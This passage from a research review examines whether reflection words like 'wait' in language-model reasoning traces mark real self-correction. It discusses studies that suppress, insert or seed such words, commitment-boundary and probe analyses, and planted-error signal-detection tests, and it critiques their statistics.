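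The method also misses every correction that comes before the first candidate. In the earlier example of 14 × 6 + 9, the model wrote 74, then "Wait", then 84, and finally 93. The first candidate is 93, so by this definition the trace contains no reflection, even though the model corrected 74 to 84. The results therefore apply only to reflection on a finished answer.

### Whether training improves first answers or corrections

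Kang and colleagues used the same division to find where the gains from training come from. They compared a 32B model and a 7B model before and after outcome RL. In the 32B model, the accuracy of the first candidate rose by 4.6 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.3. In the 7B model, the increases were 7.7 and 0.1. RL mostly improved the first answer and hardly improved the models' ability to correct it.

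This is evidence against the idea that outcome RL works mainly by teaching models to correct their finished answers. It is less relevant to the original claim about R1-Zero, because both models had already learned from long reasoning traces before this RL began. The same pattern would also appear if a model learned to correct its mistakes before stating an answer, since that would improve its first candidate answer.

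Fine-tuning on more examples of correction did not make models better at correcting themselves either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five versions of a dataset, in which between 0% and 100% of the traces contained a corrective reflection. The probability that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend. If the models learned to correct themselves from these examples, they learned no more than they did from traces that only confirmed right answers.

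### A formal definition of an "aha moment"

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro started from changes in the reasoning rather than from candidate answers. They compared the final accuracy of traces with and without a reasoning shift, which in their definition needs both an explicit cue and a material revision. Most of their 1.04 million traces came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained separately on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. The rest came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, trained on mathematics. They sampled eight traces per problem at each temperature, at regular checkpoints during RL.

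They reserve the term "aha moment" for something stricter than a shift. It applies to a problem *q* and a checkpoint *k*, and it has three conditions:

1. *P_i(correct | q) < δ₁* for every earlier checkpoint *i*, so the model used to fail the problem.
2. *P_i(shift | q) < δ₂* for every earlier checkpoint *i*, so the model seldom changed course on it.
3. *P_k(correct | q, shift) − P_k(correct | q) > δ₃*, so at checkpoint *k* the traces with a shift are right more often than traces in general.

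By this definition, aha moments are very rare. The detector flagged 1.79% of samples across all checkpoints and temperatures. The definition requires the shift to be both new and useful, which counting "wait" cannot establish.

However, some of the rarity comes from the definition. The second condition rules out any problem on which the model regularly changed course, even if those changes were useful. The third condition is easy to meet by luck with only eight traces. If only one trace is right and it is also the only one with a shift, the measured gain is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percentage points.

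Several of the published examples have this form. In one, the model has to find the minimum of a sum of fractions. After finding that its approach gives no finite minimum, it switches to a standard inequality and gets the correct answer, 64. This is a real change of method. In another, the problem asks for a sum of absolute values of integers. The correct total is 27 but the trace gives −1/27, so the grader seems to have accepted a wrong answer.

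### Why traces with shifts are less accurate

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe shifts as "generally harmful to accuracy". But shifts might not cause the lower accuracy, because models may shift more often when they are already likely to get the answer wrong.

The mix of tasks explains part of the gap. About 83% of the traces with shifts come from Rush Hour, and the model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, with or without a shift. If the three tasks had the same weight in both groups, the gap would shrink from nearly 14 points to about 7.

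Problems within a task also differ in difficulty, so the regressions include problem fixed effects, which compare traces of the same problem with one another. The table shows the accuracy of traces with a shift minus the accuracy of traces without one, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Share of traces with a shift | Raw difference | Difference with problem fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
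| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In mathematics, fixed effects remove 55% to 78% of the raw difference, so most of the apparent harm came from hard problems, on which models shift more and fail more.

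The remaining 5 to 8 points could still come from selection, because attempts at the same problem differ too. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 80 attempts it makes no mistake, never shifts and gets the right answer. In the other 20 it makes a mistake early. It shifts in ten of those and recovers in four of the ten. It never recovers without a shift. Traces with a shift are then right 40% of the time and traces without one 89% of the time (80 of 90), even though shifting only helped. Fixed effects cannot correct for this, since all 100 traces concern the same problem. Researchers would instead need to compare traces that had made the same mistake by the same point.

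### The crossword exception

In the raw crossword results, 20.1% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 9.6% of the others. The advantage was largest when the model always chose its most likely next token (temperature 0), where 36.6% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 8.3% of the others. At temperature 0.7, traces with a shift did slightly worse than the others.

One possible reason is that a crossword solver can often tell when an answer is wrong. The clue gives the number of letters, and the prompt told the model to check the letter count and to reconsider if any check failed. So a shift in this task may be more likely to follow a real error than a vague doubt.

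The evidence is thin, though, because only about 1,000 crossword traces contained a shift, they came from 130 clues, and at temperature 0 the eight attempts at a clue should be nearly identical. With fixed effects, the advantage falls to 3.3 points, which is compatible with no effect (*p* = 0.26). The appendix has separate estimates for the lower temperatures, where the raw advantage is greatest, but these do not seem to have been adjusted for the problem, since each equals the raw difference multiplied by the share of traces with a shift.

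### How the cue requirement biases the comparison

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that requiring a cue makes shifts look rarer than they are. The requirement can also distort the difference in accuracy, because corrections made without a cue end up in the comparison group.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 traces contain a shift with a cue and 9 of these are right, while 388 of the other 970 are right. Traces with a shift then look worse, at 30% against 40%. But if 30 of the 970 contain a silent shift and 24 of those are right, the difference reverses, because 33 of the 60 traces with a shift are right, or 55%, compared with 39% of the traces with no shift. This is an extreme case, since a silent shift in 3% of uncued traces is about the highest rate consistent with the human check of 100 such traces. Still, shifts with cues are rare enough for a small number of missed shifts to matter.

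The choice of cues probably adds to the problem. Besides "wait" and "actually", the list includes "contradiction", "dead end", "won't work" and "doesn't make sense", which models use when an attempt is failing. A model that smoothly replaces a poor method with a better one has less reason to use these phrases.

### Conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1

To see whether larger models behave differently, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. In the main text, they say 0.00% to 0.25% of R1's traces on MATH-500 contained a shift, but the table they cite lists rates of 4.70% to 5.17%, or 188 to 207 shifts in 4,000 traces at each temperature.

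These figures conflict, and a difference in definition cannot explain why, because the text refers to the same table. The higher rate is more credible because it comes with counts, and those counts match the pooled rate of 4.96% in a second table. The sentence in the text may be left over from an earlier version. With the higher rate, R1 was right in 17% to 25% of traces with a shift and 53% to 56% of those without.

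Even the corrected figures may not represent R1's normal behaviour. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was strangely low, since Kang and colleagues note that the best models exceed 95% on that benchmark. The mathematics prompt included an instruction to use at most 750 tokens, which is very few for a model that usually reasons at length, and the judge received only part of any long trace.

The same concern applies to the models trained for the study. Training on mathematics also limited responses to 750 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 31% to 35%. Shifts did not become more useful as training went on, but these runs are weak evidence about models that learn to write traces many times as long and improve much more.

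### "Wait" before and after the probability jump

Comparing whole traces cannot show whether a marker came before or after the model had found its answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive points, prompted the model for an answer at each, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability tended to rise suddenly. *Oops, Wait* places the "probability jump" at the point where the average probability over the next four steps exceeds the average over the previous four by the largest amount.

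Hwang and colleagues then classify every "wait" as a "rethink" if it comes before the jump, as in "Wait, but in this case", or a "recall" if it comes after, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". The names suggest functions, but the classification uses only position, so a "wait" that opens a careful check would count as a rethink if it came before the jump. They give examples in which the wording fits the names, but they don't measure how often it does.

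The position of "wait" helps distinguish two models that both use the word heavily. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B have the same base model and both learned from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, but the first learned from about 800,000 and the second from only about 1,000. In correct traces, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and a similar number of recalls, so a count of "wait" would make it look like the more reflective model. But a rethink in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

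These results are correlational, as Hwang and colleagues say. They looked for a rise within 384 tokens of each "wait". A model can do a lot of ordinary calculation in that space, so the word may mark the start of a useful passage without contributing to it. "Wait" was also more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. R1's average probability of starting a paragraph with "wait" was 25.8% in incorrect traces and 15.4% in correct ones. As with shifts, the model may simply write "wait" more often when a problem is hard.

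*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a single trace in which the word "wait" has at least three textual roles. The first "wait", at token 54, introduces a check that uncovers a misreading of the problem. The second introduces a small correction. The third, at token 575, expresses confusion. The fourth comes before renewed doubt about a step that the model had already confirmed, which adds about 700 tokens.

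### The same markers on both sides of the commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a similar method to find when a model settles on its final answer, right or wrong. They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning and added the words "Therefore, the final answer is". The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in the model's confidence, *p_i − p_{i−1}*, where *p_i* is its confidence after sentence *i*. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest in the same trace.

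Models often wrote a great deal after the boundary. Gemma-4-26B tended to reach it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the test set. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after this point "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

They also counted how many sentences had a marker such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. The rates were similar before and after the boundary in all three models. "Let's" was slightly more common before it in two models, but no marker was more common on the same side in all three. Seeing "wait" at the start of a sentence is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is still choosing its answer.

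The traces did contain revisions before the boundary. In about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the model at least once confidently gave an answer other than its final one when made to answer early. Some of these changes may never appear in the text as candidate answers, and the method of Kang and colleagues would miss those. But a model made to answer early may also produce a guess it would not otherwise have adopted.

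Calling everything after the boundary "epiphenomenal" is probably too strong. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers after the boundary in traces from gpt-oss-20b and left the earlier text intact, the answer stayed the same in 72% of traces. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed half of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in only 27%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but changing the later numbers still changed the answer in more than a quarter of traces. Scalena and colleagues also warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might serve purposes that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

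### When reconsideration coincides with a change of belief

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports a more favourable view of reflection. The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict its answer to multiple-choice questions as the reasoning progressed. The probes could often identify the final answer before it appeared in the trace, so the team called some of the text "performative". But changes of direction such as backtracking tended to occur where the probes registered a shift in the model's belief.

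This result is compatible with the finding that markers are equally common on both sides of the boundary, because an inflection is a turn in the reasoning, whereas Scalena and colleagues counted opening words. If only some uses of "wait" introduce a turn, the turns could coincide with changes of belief even though the word appears everywhere. Alternatively, traces with large changes of belief may contain more inflections overall, without each inflection falling at the moment of change. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to label the same sentences for wording and textual role, then compare each group with the probe's readings before and after the sentence.

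### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

All of these methods classify a check partly by its result. Suppose a model settles on 74, then checks it and changes to 84, its final answer. The probability of 84 rises most at the check, so the check falls at or before the boundary. If the model had settled on 84 first and the same check had confirmed it, the check would fall after the boundary. The finding that later text rarely changes the answer therefore follows partly from how these methods place the boundary, because a passage that did change the answer would usually have moved it.

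The robe problem shows what this leaves out. After reaching 3 bolts, DeepSeek-R1 considered and rejected another reading of "half that much". Kang and colleagues would class this passage as confirmatory if the model then restated 3, and Hwang and colleagues would probably class a "wait" there as a recall. But the model tested an interpretation that could have led to a different answer, so the passage's textual role is verification. The repeated sum earlier in the trace, which R1 may only have copied, would get the same classification.

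A real check and an empty repetition both leave a correct answer unchanged, so they should look different only when the answer is wrong.

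## Experiments that remove or insert the words

Researchers have tested how markers such as "wait" affect what a model does by blocking them during generation, inserting them where the model would otherwise have carried on or stopped, and changing how often they occur in training data. These experiments are needed because observing a model write "wait" cannot show what it would have done without the word.

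### Blocking a word during generation

At each step, a language model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *z_v*, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)*

Token suppression sets the logit of a banned token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The probabilities of the other tokens rise proportionally so that they still sum to 1. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "Wait" with probability 0.6, "So" with 0.3 and "Let" with 0.1. Banning "Wait" raises "So" to 0.75 and "Let" to 0.25. If the sentence then becomes "So the answer is 84", the ban has removed a check, but if it becomes "Let me test that", the ban has only changed how the check begins.

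A long word may consist of several tokens. If "Alternatively" has three, the ban blocks only the third, and only when it would directly follow the first two. By then the model has written most of the word and must finish it in some other way.

Prompt suppression is a gentler method in which the prompt instructs the model to reason in formal, objective language and lists words to avoid. This can change the whole style of a trace, and the model may not comply.

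*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, from May 2026, compares the two methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng used 35 markers and four test sets: BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro, AIME 2024 and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). Each cell of the table shows the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt, then the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

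| Model | Test set | No suppression | Prompt suppression | Token suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 / 64.5 | 33.1 / 81.3 | 28.5 / 64.2 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 7.7 / 37.8 | 9.4 / 43.4 | 8.9 / 38.8 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1 / 35.3 | 6.7 / 40.0 | 10.1 / 36.3 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6 / 95.9 | 78.2 / 96.0 | 75.6 / 95.1 |
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 / 90.9 | 61.6 / 91.1 | 66.0 / 91.5 |
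| 7B | MMLU-Pro | 38.7 / 70.1 | 32.7 / 70.2 | 41.5 / 72.0 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6 / 48.1 | 23.3 / 46.7 | 23.4 / 58.8 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 91.2 / 97.3 | 87.7 / 98.0 | 89.5 / 98.3 |

Accuracy often held or improved, but on first attempts it rose in eight of the sixteen comparisons with the unsuppressed model and fell in the other eight. With 16 attempts, it rose in 13. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng take the gains with 16 attempts as a sign that suppression makes correct reasoning easier to reach, but more varied guessing would have the same effect. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, and a model that picks at random between two will almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts.

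Some of the AIME figures are too noisy to interpret. Under prompt suppression, the 1.5B model solved 6.7% of the problems with one attempt and 23.3% with two. On average, two attempts cannot solve more than twice as many problems as one, so at least one of these figures must be far from the model's true rate.

### Reflection without the banned words

To check whether the models still reflected, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng had GPT-5.4-mini sort responses by whether they reflected before reaching an answer, afterwards, both or not at all. The two suppression methods differed most clearly for the 7B model on GSM8K. Nearly all the responses that had previously reflected still did under token suppression, which prevented the model from producing the banned words. Reflection largely stopped under prompt suppression, where the model was told to use formal language.

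First-attempt accuracy fell by 1.7 points under token suppression and by 3.5 under prompt suppression. If the checks had been catching some errors, we would expect a larger fall under prompt suppression, where reflection stopped. But writing formally may itself have lowered accuracy.

This is good evidence that the model can reflect without the banned words, but weaker evidence that reflection needs no markers, because the list omits many common ones, including "but", "however", "actually" and "check". In one published example of token suppression, the model answers 170 to a problem about apples, writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and changes its answer to 350. The quoted sentence marks the revision as explicitly as "wait" would.

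The judge could also be wrong if it relied on the word "Wait", which appears in three of the four examples of reflection in its instructions but not in the example of a response without reflection. However, this bias would make it find too little reflection under token suppression, so it cannot explain why reflection seemed to persist.

Prompt suppression did not reliably remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro it could make "wait" more frequent. Its effects on accuracy are therefore better evidence about a change of style than about reasoning without markers.

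### A broad list and a short limit

The ban interferes with ordinary mathematics as well as with reflection, because the banned words include "I", "we", "Let", "Case", "Assume" and "Using". Without them, a model cannot begin a solution with "Let x be the number of apples" or split a proof into "Case 1" and "Case 2".

As a control, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng suppressed other words, chosen either at random or to match the markers' frequency. In all 32 comparisons, first-attempt accuracy was higher with the markers suppressed than with the control words suppressed, but in seven of them the difference was less than half a point. The control lists also contain words such as "total", "value", "first" and "that". Suppressing "total" may hurt a model's accuracy on word problems more than suppressing "wait" does. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the conclusion that markers have a specific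 functional role.

The limit of 4,096 tokens per response is a bigger problem. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, allowed the same two models about eight times as many. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model used 16,400 tokens on average and the 7B model used 13,800. Their accuracy without suppression was 31.7% and 50.8%, compared with 15.1% and 21.6% under the short limit. At 4,096 tokens the models must often have hit the limit before finishing, so a ban that shortened their traces could have raised accuracy just by letting more traces finish.

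The limit also distorts the reflection counts, because the judge was instructed to label incomplete responses as having no reflection. Both problems are much smaller on GSM8K, where the two models averaged under 1,600 tokens when they had room to write more. The GSM8K contrast is therefore more trustworthy than the AIME results.

### Larger models with room to finish

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested larger models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Their method, NoWait, bans 17 words, including "but", "check", "verify", "another" and "now" as well as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". It also bans any token that contains one of the 17, except for accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

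| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

These models wrote considerably less and remained about as accurate. The small gains and losses on AIME mean little, because each test has only 30 problems. Over five runs, QwQ-32B's 2-point loss on AIME 2024 is three answers out of 150.

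One published trace shows that a model can still check its work when the words are banned. With all words available, Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times on an AMC problem, interrupting itself with phrases such as "let me check again". With the words banned, it still discarded a root that did not fit and substituted its solution into both original equations, which is verification regardless of the wording.

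NoWait lowered scores more for three smaller Qwen3 models, which have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were trained by distillation. They lost about as much as Qwen3-32B on AMC 2023, but more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the keywords to keep their reasoning coherent, whereas RL-trained models do not.

Size could also explain the difference within the Qwen3 family, because the RL-trained model is the largest. Phi-4-reasoning-plus held up well with only 14 billion parameters, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. But both it and QwQ-32B learned from reasoning traces before their RL. The useful comparison is therefore between models trained only on traces and models that then had RL, and no experiment here isolates the effect of the added RL.

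The losses seem to conflict with Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng's results, in which a distilled 7B model did slightly better on AIME 2024 under token suppression. The token limits probably explain much of the conflict. Liu, Shen and colleagues gave three R1-distilled models a limit of 32,000 tokens and blocked all but the most confident uses of "wait", and AIME 2024 accuracy fell by 3.4 to 4.1 points. Even these drops are uncertain, because a milder form of the block raised the 7B model's accuracy by 6 points.

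### Blocking only hesitant uses

The milder version comes from an attempt to remove only some reflections. Liu, Shen and colleagues define a self-affirmation reflection as one that affirms what the trace has already said, usually after a correct step. They had a language model label reflections in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its labels were 80.6% accurate on 20 problems they annotated by hand. "Wait" tended to have a lower probability when it opened a self-affirmation reflection than when it opened another kind.

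They found a possible reason when they generated several continuations from the same point. At some points, the model checked its work whether it began with "Wait", "Let me double-check" or "Just to make sure". At others, it reflected only if it began with "Wait", and otherwise continued towards an answer. Banning "wait" therefore changes only the wording at the first kind of point, but can prevent reflection at the second.

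Liu, Shen and colleagues therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold. With the best threshold for each of five models, traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy stayed within a point of the original. When they raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, which also blocked more confident uses, average accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points in four of the five models. They attribute such losses to removing necessary reflections.

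However, the method may not target self-affirmation as precisely as its name implies. The analysis of probabilities supported a threshold of 0.3 or lower, but at 0.3 traces became only 0.6% to 6.5% shorter. The largest reductions in length came at 0.7 and 0.9, which probably removed many other reflections too.

The earlier work that a trace affirms can also be wrong. One of the paper's examples is a problem about counting the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if the books on each subject must stay together. The paper presents one point in the trace as self-affirmation, but the answer affirmed there, 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, ignores the condition on the English books. The correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, so a reflection at this point could have been useful.

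Kou and colleagues tried a related idea, blocking the marker after steps that the model had written with little uncertainty. They had set success criteria in advance, and the method did not meet them on the four models they tested.

### What unchanged accuracy leaves open

If accuracy holds after a ban, the banned words may have had no effect on the reasoning, but the model may also have done the same reasoning with different opening words, as on GSM8K. Gains and losses can also cancel out. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and that writing "wait" led it to correct six answers and spoil six others. Without the word, it would get the first six wrong and the other six right, so it would still solve 80 even though the ban changed twelve answers.

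A model can also make too few mistakes on a test to show whether checking helps, as in Kang and colleagues' results on MATH-500. The AIME 2024 test set has only 30 problems, so a loss of about 3 points would mean one fewer correct answer.

A fall in accuracy is no easier to interpret, because the ban makes the model write text it would otherwise rarely produce. This can disrupt its reasoning whether or not the banned word had a function. Results also vary between studies. Kou and colleagues contrast NoWait with an experiment by Qian and colleagues (2025) in which suppressing similar words did reduce accuracy, and they conclude that deletion alone cannot show what a marker does.

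### Appending "wait" and trying again

Researchers have also added markers. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in *s1*. When their model tried to end its reasoning, they appended "Wait" instead of letting it stop. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The model received more room to reason as well as the word, so either could have caused the gain.

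d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested a similar intervention on a much larger scale. They let Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem, then queried it again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across all checkpoints and temperatures, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Spontaneous shifts had gone with lower accuracy in the same model, so it seems to matter whether the model changes course on its own or a researcher prompts it to.

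When a model answers the same problems twice, some answers will change by chance. If it solves a problem with probability *p* and the second pass is a fresh attempt, its answer goes from wrong to right with probability *p(1 − p)* and from right to wrong with the same probability. A fresh attempt should therefore produce as many losses as gains and leave average accuracy unchanged.

On MATH-500, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The second pass was therefore better than a fresh attempt under the original conditions, though it also turned nearly a quarter of the right answers wrong. On crosswords, 5,380 answers went from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong, which is close to what fresh attempts would produce, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

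The improvement in mathematics still does not show that "wait" or the request to reconsider was responsible. The cue also tells the model to think step by step, an instruction researchers had used for years to elicit longer reasoning. Any text that gave the model another chance to work on the problem might also have helped. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three more differently worded cues, but all of them asked the model to reconsider, so they cannot separate the effect of the request from that of the second pass. The main comparison is with the first pass alone. A second pass with a neutral cue, or with none, would show how much the words add.

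The gains were larger on problems where the model's first response was more uncertain. This helps decide when to prompt a second attempt, but it has the same ambiguity, because another attempt can also help most on those problems.

### "Wait" compared with "Next"

Kou and colleagues did compare against a neutral word. They took 300 partial traces that were correct so far and that the model had originally continued without a revision. They then added "Wait", "Hold on", "Hmm", the neutral "Next" or nothing, and checked whether the next three sentences revised the last step. Because they checked only three sentences, a longer trace had no extra chance to count as a revision.

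| Inserted text | Base model | Final OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next" | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm" | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait" | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on" | 13.3% | 21.3% |

These percentages are the share of continuations that an LLM judge labelled as revisions. If those labels are right, "Wait" does more than extend the text, and RL strengthened its effect. "Hold on" worked about as well, so the effect would depend on what the phrase means rather than on one familiar word. By the same labels, "Wait" had an even larger effect on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which almost never writes the word, so a model could respond to a marker that it doesn't use.

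But the labels come from Kou and colleagues' main judge, which missed most of the revisions in the experts' audit of such continuations. With a second judge, the gap between "Wait" and "Next" at the final checkpoint was 6.2 percentage points instead of 15.3. Kou and colleagues also tried to detect changed values without a judge and found no effect, but their detector was unreliable, so they regard the whole test as inconclusive.

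Inserting "Wait" may also have prompted the model to look at a step again much more often than it made the model change anything. Every step labelled as revised was already correct, so a real change of value would usually have introduced an error. Yet only about 0.3% of the labelled revisions after "Wait" at the final checkpoint replaced a right value with a wrong one.

### Changing the words in training data

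Researchers can also alter the training data, so that a model may learn different habits, rather than ban words it already uses. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a language model on long reasoning traces after changing parts of them. Performance changed little when they removed reasoning keywords or trained on incorrect samples. The structure of the traces affected performance far more than the content of individual steps did.

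This result is compatible with the losses of distilled models under NoWait. A model that never saw the keywords can learn to connect its steps in another way, while one that learned to begin its checks with "wait" may struggle when the word is suddenly banned. The keyword result does not show whether the models trained without these words checked their work as often as the others.

Gandhi and colleagues varied the behaviours instead of the words. With the same outcome-based RL, Llama-3.2-3B improved much less than Qwen2.5-3B at Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Llama caught up when they fine-tuned it before RL on examples of behaviours such as verification and backtracking. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right answers, but placeholder text of the same length did not help.

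The placeholder result makes it unlikely that longer responses alone caused the improvement. But the priming examples presumably contained both the behaviours and the phrases that usually accompany them. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a model's starting repertoire affects what RL can achieve. It does not separate the effect of the behaviours from the effect of their wording.

### Seeding a model with "Wait"

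In 2026, Kou and colleagues came closer to that separation by varying the word and keeping the rest of the trace fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 short, correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait". Other versions of the same traces used "Next" or no opener. They predicted that outcome RL would make the seeded word more common, then applied it for 400 steps.

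| Seed word and response limit | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after RL | "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait", 3,072 tokens | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |
| "Wait", 8,192 tokens | 43.9% → 68.2% | 7.45 → below 0.01 (finished responses) |
| "Next", 8,192 tokens | 40.2% → 66.6% | 0.02 → 0 |

After RL with the shorter limit, the model no longer wrote "wait" even once in more than 3 million tokens, although its accuracy had nearly doubled. A version seeded with only 64 traces also stopped using the word.

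Pressure to avoid the token limit is unlikely to be the main reason "wait" disappeared during RL. With the limit at 3,072 tokens, 48.4% of the seeded model's responses reached it before RL and so earned no reward. RL therefore favoured shorter responses, and "wait" might have disappeared along with the long ones as the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. With the limit at 8,192, only 23.3% of responses reached it before RL and 18.6% afterwards, but "wait" still disappeared, including from responses that finished.

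The accuracy gain did not depend on the word either. Under the longer limit, the model seeded with "Next" gained 26.4 points and the model seeded with "Wait" gained 24.3. This comparison is better evidence than one between released models because the two runs shared a base model, seed traces and training recipe.

Kou and colleagues conclude that their RL recipe penalised the marker itself. But under the shorter limit, the same recipe also reduced "Next" to about 12% of its seeded rate, so RL may have been removing sentence openers that contributed nothing, including "Wait". The seed traces used "Wait" only as an opener, so the model could have learned to write it without learning to check anything afterwards. But OLMo-3 learned the word from a large body of reasoning traces, and the developers' RL made it more common. To test whether RL keeps a useful marker, researchers would need to seed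 a model with traces in which "Wait" introduces real corrections and compare it with one that learned the same corrections without the word.

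## Planted errors as a test of what the markers signal

If "wait" signals that something has gone wrong, a model should write it more often after a mistake than after a correct step. This is hard to check in ordinary traces, because someone first has to find the mistakes, and models make few of them on problems they can solve. Several teams have therefore planted mistakes in traces and recorded what the model writes next.

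### Hits and false alarms

Kou and colleagues took partial solutions in which every step was correct and copied each one with a single arithmetic error added. For example, 14 × 6 = 84 might become 14 × 6 = 74. They let the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. They used a program to search for the markers instead of the LLM judges that had proved unreliable elsewhere in the study.

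The hit rate, *HR*, is the share of continuations with a marker after an error. The false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the share with a marker after a correct step. A high hit rate means little by itself. A model that wrote "wait" after 90% of all steps, right or wrong, would have a hit rate of 90%, but the word would carry no information about errors. Kou and colleagues therefore combined the two rates into two measures from signal detection theory:

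*d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)*

*c = −(z(HR) + z(FA)) / 2*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is 0 if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, *c*, measures how rarely the model writes the marker overall, so a lower value means it writes the marker more often. The model that wrote "wait" after 90% of steps, whether correct or not, would have a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −1.28.

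| "Wait" within two sentences | OLMo-3 base model | Final RL-Zero checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| After a planted error (hits) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| After a correct step (false alarms) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the base model, *z*(0.471) is −0.073 and *z*(0.199) is −0.845. Their difference is 0.772, and the negative of half their sum is 0.459.

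After RL, the model wrote "wait" much more often after errors and slightly more often after correct steps. It therefore used the word more readily, but its use of the word also distinguished errors from correct steps better. The same was true of the full list of markers, for which *d′* rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and *c* fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

This test links "wait" to errors much more convincingly than a word count does, because the two versions of each partial solution differ only in the planted error. It doesn't show why sensitivity rose. The trained model may have detected more errors, or it may have detected the same number and written "wait" more consistently when it did.

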